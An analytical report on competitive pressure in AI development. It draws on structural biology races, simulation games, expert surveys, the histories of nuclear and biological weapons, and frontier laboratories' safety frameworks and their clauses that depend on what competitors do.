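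Structural biologists once had an informal way to prevent these races. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually let that team finish the work. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists now tend to keep their projects secret. Some journals have promised to treat a paper that comes second as if it were new. In RAND's terms, this raises B, the reward for coming second. Hill and Stein don't recommend less competition overall, because competition also encourages effort and they could not measure all of its effects.

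### Simulated races and expert opinion

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represented the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. In each turn they divided up their research effort and chose other actions, some of them in secret. They could negotiate treaties and launch cyberattacks. When a team built the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helped determine whether it was safe.

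When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. Those pursuing the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement. Many players were familiar with the risks, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

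These observations come from three facilitators who helped to design the game, ran it and then co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also encourage racing, because each team has its own conditions for victory and the companies pull ahead unless governments act early. After a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. The games are good evidence that informed people can persuade themselves to race under such rules, but much weaker evidence that they would do so if the danger were real.

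*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts for their opinions on how serious 24 AI risks are. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest.

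On average, the experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6 percent if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, the estimate fell to 10 percent or less, but five other risks, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, stayed above 10 percent.

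These percentages are averages of what respondents believe, as the survey states, and there is no record of past AI races to check them against. The survey is also not fully independent of the other work, because Han, one of its many authors, co-wrote the experiment, and Alexander Saeri, its first author, co-wrote the paper on Intelligence Rising.

### From these settings to AI laboratories and states

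Of these settings, structural biology is the most like frontier AI development. In both, skilled teams decide when their work is ready and gain a great deal from finishing first. But the Protein Data Bank assesses every structure in the same way, while AI laboratories largely choose their own safety tests. There are also only a few frontier laboratories, and their models differ in many ways besides the competitive pressure under which they were developed. A study like Hill and Stein's of AI laboratories would need a measure of care that the laboratories don't control, and a group of comparable developers with less reason to hurry.

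The size of the effect may not carry over to AI either. Customers and courts give AI companies reasons for care that protein scientists may lack. But carelessness could also do much more harm in AI. Another team can determine a protein's structure again, but there may be no second attempt after an AI system escapes its makers' control, so a small loss of care that would be tolerable in most products could be disastrous in AI.

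None of this evidence comes from governments making real decisions. A person playing online for £2 has no voters, generals or intelligence services to consider, and a team in a role-playing game has only imaginary ones. Officials might restrain one another or make one another more fearful. If governments copy their rivals, as the players in the experiment seemed to, visible restraint could spread as well as recklessness. The best evidence on that comes from what governments did when they believed earlier technologies would decide their security.

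## What earlier strategic technologies did to those who could build them

States have often faced technologies that they thought a rival might build first. The strongest claim about these situations is that individual decisions matter little in the long run, because competition determines which technologies spread. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote several of the works described above, proposed a mechanism for this in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and carries society along with it.

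### Selection and choice

Critics of determinism objected that technology forces nobody to do anything, because people can choose whether to use it. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition pushes them to use it, an argument he repeated in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A group can ignore an invention for as long as everyone else does. Once one group has used it to become richer or stronger, the others must copy that group or lose resources to it.

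In the games described earlier, each side picks the move with the best payoff, but selection can happen without any such calculation. Suppose there are ten equally rich countries. One adopts a technology that raises its growth from 1 to 3 percent a year, and the other nine refuse it on principle. Even if none of them changes its mind, the adopter's share of total income rises from 10 percent to 23 percent after 50 years and 44 percent after a century.

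Conquest speeds this up by removing the countries that abstain, and imitation does so by letting leaders copy a winner before they have lost anything. Dafoe calls this anticipation vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building plane after plane to see which ones crash. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war and reform its army in advance. But this makes the outcome depend again on the government's choices, which can be mistaken. A wind tunnel tests wings in real air, while a general staff may greatly overestimate the enemy it is preparing for.

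Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and a social order headed by the samurai lasted more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within 15 years a revolution had overthrown the shogunate, and the new government began learning Western industry and warfare. Dafoe exaggerates when he says Japan lost the technology of firearms. It still had guns and coastal batteries in 1853, but they were no match for Perry's. Because it was surrounded by sea, Japan could fall behind for longer than a country with powerful neighbours on its land borders.

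Statistical evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. Using two hundred years of data, they found that countries adopt technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states, which they treat as a sign of stronger competition, and that changes in concentration come before changes in adoption. This supports imitation more than elimination, because they explain faster adoption by leaders seeing a threat and changing their policies.

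Competition may also affect how states govern themselves. *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) connects states' internal structure to technology and to competitive pressure under "anarchy", the absence of any authority above states. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) gives an older example. Medieval Europe had city-states and leagues of trading towns as well as kingdoms. Sovereign territorial states had an advantage over the alternatives because they standardised such things as weights and measures, and their more orderly economies came with a greater capacity to wage war.

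Dafoe gives a milder example from Britain, which long preferred small power stations under local control. He says the country accepted a national grid when war made the old system too costly. He dates this to the Second World War, but Parliament had already created the grid in 1926, after the First. By the same reasoning, a country that wanted a person to approve every military decision could keep that rule only while the delay did it little harm.

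How far the claim holds depends on the scale of the question. Dafoe compares the dispute to one about water, where wind and falling stones explain the ripples but the Moon explains the tides. Similarly, historians who study a single invention see people making choices, while those who compare centuries see more productive and better-armed societies displacing others. The strength of competition matters too, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

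The theory is also hard to test, as Dafoe acknowledges. Leaders who have come to fear a rival behave much like leaders who simply want power, so almost any weapons programme can look like evidence for it. Conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945, so selection now works slowly if at all. It explains the worldwide spread of guns over several centuries much better than it predicts whether one government will build one system in the next ten years.

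### The life cycle of a strategic technology

Decades are a more useful scale for AI policy. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) looked for a pattern in how governments, firms and researchers treat strategic general purpose technologies. She uses this term for technologies with many uses that could produce vast economic value and substantially affect national security.

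In her model, the state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers (those in universities and non-profit institutes) want to do research and usually to share it. These goals stay the same as the technology matures, but who holds the money, skill and legal power changes.

| Phase | The state | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
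| Emergence and promise | Pays for most early research | Mostly stay out, because profits are too uncertain | Make the main discoveries and depend on public money |
| Commercialisation and proliferation | Wants military uses, relies more on firms and begins to fear the technology's spread | Pay for more of the research and sell products worldwide | Take more company money and form an international community |
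| Consolidation and contestation | Regulates more, typically after a shocking failure or misuse | A few dominate, but they face more laws and public scrutiny | Contribute less of the innovation and face more limits on sharing it |

The model predicts that the state will need firms more while trusting them less. The state has to buy their technology to keep up with other states, but firms also want to sell it to those other states, which the state wants to prevent.

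Leung compared the model with the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. In all three, the government came to depend on commercial technology and tried to stop firms from spreading it abroad. Some of the sharpest conflicts were over cryptography, the science of codes. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, pressed researchers to withdraw papers, used a secrecy law to seize patents and secretly lobbied for weaker encryption standards.

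Her predictions about public opposition and ethical disputes were less accurate. She expected the public to turn against firms that sold to the state, but found this only in cryptography. She also expected researchers to clash with firms over ethics, but found this only in biotechnology, where the disputes were about patents and openness. She attributes these gaps to the kind of firm involved. Aerospace companies depend on government contracts, and the public expects them to serve the state. Few people have heard of the firms that work on defences against biological weapons. Apple and Google have more reason to heed public opinion because they sell to consumers.

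Leung built the model from earlier literature and what she calls general intuition, then refined it partly in response to these three histories, so its good fit with them is weaker evidence than it seems. AI after 2019 is a better test because she could not have adjusted the model to fit it.

### Leung's predictions for AI

In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung predicted that the American government would restrict AI firms more, particularly through export controls, and would press them harder to serve national defence. She expected some firms to face protests over military work while others sold to the state with little opposition. She also expected researchers to lose political influence, although employee protests at the time made them look powerful.

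The prediction about export controls came true in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It widened the restrictions a year later. Domestic limits on firms came more slowly. Outside the European Union, governments hesitated to pass general AI laws, partly because they feared losing ground to other countries. The model gives too little weight to this effect. In the model, stronger state control follows naturally as a technology matures, but a government that fears its rivals has a reason to control exports tightly and domestic development loosely.

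Leung was also right about defence work, though the division between willing and unwilling firms proved less stable than she expected. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses a year earlier. Reluctant firms became more willing to do defence work, as one would expect if refusing it increasingly put them at a disadvantage.

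The evidence on researchers mostly supports her. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Universities were also no longer at the frontier by 2022, when industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. Researchers can still attract attention by resigning or issuing warnings, but that is not the same as being able to stop a contract.

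The model lists the state's goals, while the writer Sebastian Mallaby emphasises the conflicts between them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, an interview about his essay of the same name, the host says American policymakers must encourage enough innovation to stay ahead of China and keep the economy growing, prevent a national security catastrophe, and reassure an anxious public. Restrictions that help prevent a catastrophe and reassure the public can hinder innovation.

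Leung chose technologies that the United States pursued, so her cases are little help in judging when a state can safely stop. The history of nuclear and biological weapons is more useful, because influential people argued for stopping and sometimes won.

### The atomic bomb after Germany's failure

The American atomic bomb began as a precaution against a German one. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such weapons might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project. In the inequality from the start of this report, p (the chance that the rival builds the weapon) and L (the loss from being without it) both looked high.

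In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos searched the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Its scientific head concluded that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. The mission found the Germans' small experimental reactor the following April, and Germany surrendered in May.

Work on the atomic bomb sped up after Germany surrendered, which suggests that Germany was not the only reason to build it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder for speed than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because the German danger had passed, and historians know of no other scientist there who left for that reason.

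By then the project had other justifications. The United States was still fighting Japan, so the bomb had a large value, V, whatever any rival did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge, which implies a large first-mover advantage, F. The government had also built or nearly finished the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium, so stopping would have saved only a fraction of the full cost, C. In the interview, Dafoe calls this inertia technological momentum.

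Rotblat later described why his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped that it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. The project had started because of a belief about a rival, but it continued after that belief was corrected five years later. Good intelligence about Germany in 1942, before the US government had built the plants, might have made more difference, although officials would still have had the wars with Japan and Germany to consider.

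### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Several scientists and officials, including the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Eight of the committee's nine members met in late October, with Oppenheimer as chair, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon.

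The committee thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. But the bomb would need tritium, a form of hydrogen made in reactors, and making it would reduce the production of plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The members also thought that a weapon with no upper limit on its power would mainly kill civilians. Six of them wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever produce it. In effect, they argued that L was small, because if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs, of which it had about 170.

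The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed instead that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. No country could be sure its design worked without a test, and they thought other countries could probably detect one. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust. Fermi and Rabi's advice centred on the case in which neither side built, which Nicholson's railway memorandum of 1903 had left out.

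The commission itself opposed the bomb by three votes to two, but the military chiefs told President Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to be the only country with the weapon. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, doubted that setting an example could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm. Truman met his three senior advisers on the subject for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By the best-known account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could and replied that the United States had no choice. His government never asked the Soviet Union about a mutual pledge.

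Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon, and the answer settled the decision because the officials around him already considered L enormous. They were thinking partly about intimidation. Counting the cities each side could destroy would not have reassured them if they believed that allies and voters would see the Soviet Union as stronger.

Later evidence suggests that Truman was right about p. Andrei Sakharov, who began work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and was one of its principal designers, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as stupidity to exploit. But L may still have been small. Herbert York, the first director of America's second nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could have waited for signs of a Soviet test and then caught up. In the meantime it could have relied on very large atomic bombs,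 such as the 500-kiloton one it tested in November 1952. York and Sakharov could both be right, since the Soviet Union might have gone ahead alone and gained little from it, as the committee's majority had argued.

Some of the opponents then helped build the hydrogen bomb. Fermi worked on the calculations at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Hans Bethe, who had refused to take part, joined after the Korean War broke out, partly hoping to prove that the bomb could not work. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

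### States that did without nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many more could have built them. Competition therefore does not force every capable state to adopt the strongest weapon.

Sweden came close to building nuclear weapons. It was neutral, lay near the Soviet Union, and began nuclear weapons research in 1945. In 1954 its supreme commander publicly recommended acquiring the bomb, and by the late 1950s its defence researchers thought they could produce one during the following decade. The generals wanted small nuclear weapons to use against an invasion fleet and its ports.

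Sweden's ruling Social Democrats were divided over the bomb, and the party's women's federation campaigned against it. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first leaned towards building it, but around 1960 he settled on a compromise that continued research and postponed the decision to build. The military case weakened during the delay. Officers realised that the bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and critics argued that it would make Sweden a target in a nuclear war. By the mid-1960s the high command had stopped asking for it, and in 1968 Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

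American policy made this choice easier. The United States opposed a Swedish bomb and sold nuclear technology for civilian use on the condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. A secret 1960 policy document also committed the United States to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack as part of a wider response. Sweden was neutral and had no treaty promising this help, but its military cooperated quietly with Western countries and had reason to expect it. We don't know how much that expectation influenced Swedish politicians, since the domestic arguments might have been enough to persuade them.

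South Korea's behaviour changed with its confidence in its formal alliance with the United States. In 1970 and 1971 President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 of the more than 60,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee then started a secret nuclear weapons programme and tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 he told American journalists that his country would develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

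The United States reassured South Korea but also pressed it to stop, warning that the programme would endanger the alliance and the loans South Korea needed for civilian reactors. South Korea ratified the non-proliferation treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant early the next year. When President Carter announced plans in 1977 to withdraw American ground troops, Korean politicians began to talk about a bomb again.

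The alliance therefore affected both L and C. While South Korea trusted it, L was low, because American nuclear weapons could deter North Korea and its allies. The threat of losing the alliance also raised C. Both effects would have been weaker for an ally that could easily have replaced American protection.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons are the best example of a great power giving up a class of weapons before its rival did. The United States had been developing them for more than two decades when President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. He ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited further work to defence, without waiting for an agreement with the Soviet Union.

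Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use. Germs take days to act, depend on the weather and can spread to the attacker's own side. They were also cheap compared with nuclear weapons, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain from proving to poorer countries that they worked. Public anger over chemical weapons added to the pressure to end the programme. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favoured ending the programme.

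Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The General Advisory Committee had made almost the same argument in 1949, when it proposed to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with atomic ones. The argument failed in 1950 because most officials thought the hydrogen bomb would change the balance of power, and they had just had a shock from the Soviet Union. It succeeded in 1969, when few people outside the programme thought biological weapons mattered that much.

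The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for administering the treaty, but violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up a network of ostensibly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and its weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described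 the programme's scale. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former second in command, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too.

Leung credits the convention with strongly discouraging states from seeking military leadership in biotechnology for decades. That may be true of the United States, the country she studied, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Even when American officials strongly suspected the violation, the United States did not resume making biological weapons, because its restraint had never depended on Soviet compliance.

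### What made abstaining affordable

More than anything else, an ally's protection made it easier for smaller states to go without nuclear weapons, but such protection works only if somebody else has the weapons. Sweden and South Korea could do without a bomb partly because the United States had thousands. Neither of the two leading AI powers has such a protector. For their allies, the equivalent would be dependable access to a partner's best models and chips, and the Korean case suggests that restricting that access may encourage them to build their own.

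Doubts about military value allowed even a great power to stop on its own. Such doubts would be harder to sustain for AI because it has so many uses. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, criticise theories of military innovation for concentrating on narrow developments such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer may have had more profound military effects. Sweden could refuse nuclear weapons and still keep its reactors, but a country that refused AI would lose civilian benefits as well. Restraint is therefore more plausible for particular uses, or for the most dangerous systems, than for AI as a whole.

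These uses are hard to separate, however. Inspectors can measure whether plutonium has gone missing from a reactor site, but the owner of an AI model that finds software flaws can switch it from defence to attack without moving any material. Biology has the same problem because vaccine and weapons laboratories need much of the same equipment and knowledge. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

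Verification mattered less when a state had little to fear from a cheat. The United States needed none when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. Renouncing the hydrogen bomb in 1950 would have required a great deal, because the military chiefs thought a Soviet lead would be intolerable. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed relied on detecting a test, and by then the other side would already have a working design. Officials who believe a small lead in AI would be decisive are in the same position as those chiefs, and would want to detect cheating much earlier.

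Domestic opposition was most effective when it had time to work. Erlander's postponement gave the Swedish generals several years to learn what the bomb would cost them, and Sweden had no factories or warheads that would have made the project hard to abandon. By contrast, the General Advisory Committee had one weekend to deliberate, its report was secret, and Truman decided three months later.

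## AI laboratories and safety promises that depend on rivals

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could only advise their government. Frontier laboratories decide for themselves whether to train and release a model, and they continue even though some of their senior staff think AI could kill everyone. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has explained why more fully than its competitors. Its reasoning has five steps:

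1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. It is therefore better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to careless ones. Anthropic called this a "calculated bet" in the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide its model, Claude.
3. Careful developers need very capable models for their research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.
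4. Such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the laboratory needs investors and paying customers.
5. Customers want the best model they can get. A laboratory that releases its models long after its rivals loses the money for the next one, and eventually its place at the frontier.

A laboratory founded to promote safety therefore needs to move quickly. Anthropic admits this tension in the same constitution, where it wrote that commercial success brings competitive pressure and that it must be willing to give up that success if its mission requires it.

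The first step is the most doubtful. It treats p, the chance that a rival builds in the inequality at the start of this report, as fixed and close to 1. But a new laboratory gives the existing ones another competitor to fear. Sam Altman used the same argument in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, before they co-founded OpenAI. He thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Anthropic now makes a similar case about its own rivals, which include OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic each joined the race to make it safer, but adding competitors usually increases the danger in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They also produced safety research that others could use, and nobody can know how the race would have gone without them.

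### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation posts he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He thought a private company had no right to take that gamble.

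Coxon also told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared it would start to skip steps as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been there for only four months, so his account is better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of how the company behaved over time. He left before any of his shares vested, so he had no stake in making its technology sound powerful.

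Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, although they hardly disagreed about the danger.

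A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, appealed to safety-minded staff to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he accepted that people inside the companies have more information and resources than outsiders. But he argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He also rejected the belief, which he attributed to each American company, that it alone would use the technology morally. This is the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium".

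Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio therefore has an interest in the answer, but LawZero also challenges the third and fourth steps of Anthropic's argument. If LawZero can do important safety research with public money, careful researchers have less need for a company that must sell competitive models.

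Whether a researcher helps by leaving a laboratory depends on who replaces them. A less careful replacement would make matters worse. But if the pressure is structural, a careful replacement would face the same incentives, and a researcher who stays may not change much either. One departure probably makes little difference in either case. Many departures at once could slow a laboratory, because few people have the necessary skills, but they could also leave it with fewer people who would object to a dangerous release.

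Some researchers study frontier models from outside the laboratories. DNA India reported in *'AI can kill us all'* that Josh Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He can still study frontier models there if the laboratories give METR access.

Anthropic publicly replied to such criticism that it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. It had given a fuller answer in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). There it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives this as the reason its safety promises now depend partly on what its competitors do.

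### The competitor clauses

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is its published set of rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic adopted the first version in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three later added or widened clauses about what other developers do.

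| Date | Framework | How competitors can affect it | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones | A 2023 exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones | A 2024 version without this condition |
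| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones | A 2023 version that allowed release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are demonstrably careful | A commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |

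OpenAI's clause has the clearest limits. The company must first confirm that a rival has released such a system. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google's clause sets none of these conditions.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The 2025 clause, by contrast, allows OpenAI to loosen its rules if a rival is careless.

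Anthropic's 2026 revision went furthest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes the earlier policy as including a commitment to pause. Anthropic says the old policy required it to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did, but this leaves out the exception it put in a footnote in October 2024. Under that exception, Anthropic still promised strict safeguards unless its rivals were careless. The 2026 revision reversed that default by turning Anthropic's strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

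What remains binding is a shorter list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain regardless, and three promises in an appendix. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
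- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily delay.

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic fears most. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases too. In the current text, it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves it free to decide against a pause.

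Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as one reason for the change. He told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He said he had pushed for the revision for about a year, and he welcomed the new duties to publish risk reports and seek outside review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not.

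### When a lone pause reduces the risk

The argument for competitor clauses is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one laboratory's badly guarded model, a second laboratory achieves little by strengthening its own safeguards, because the terrorist will use the first laboratory's model. The stronger safeguards still block some legitimate work by biologists.

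Loss of control is different, because each powerful system may bring its own chance of disaster. If two laboratories each run an independent 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. If one laboratory stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls by almost half, to 5 percent.

Anthropic expects that a pause would also change the remaining laboratory's behavior. That laboratory might take more risks without a careful competitor to be compared with or safety research to borrow. If its risk rose above 9.75 percent, the pause would make the world more dangerous. Its risk would have to nearly double, and nobody has measured whether a careful laboratory influences the others that much. Anthropic applies its argument to catastrophic risk in general, although the argument is much more convincing for misuse than for loss of control.

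The clauses can also allow a single reckless newcomer to lower the standard for every laboratory, if each needs only to be somewhat safer than the worst one. OpenAI's conditions guard against this by requiring that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. These are real checks, but none of them gives an outsider a veto.

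Conditional promises can still make restraint easier. In a coordination game, a public promise to match a competitor's safety gives that competitor some reason to be cautious. Such a promise works only if each laboratory can see what the others are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

### Testing, reports and delays

The laboratories' conduct gives some idea of how much the pressure has affected them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the final safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

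The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers were getting only days to assess OpenAI's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight but people need time to discover dangers that nobody thought to ask about.

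Safety reports have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. People used these models before any outsider could check the company's reasoning, though a late report does not prove that the tests were late.

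On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the relevant dangers did not depend much on theft by insiders, and it did not mention competitors. That explanation may be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting a technical mistake or making the standard easier to meet.

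Laboratories have also delayed releases. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic thus held Claude back while it was ahead and released it after a rival caught up, much as the first promise in its 2026 appendix would allow. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not withdraw the model once it was out. OpenAI released it in early August.

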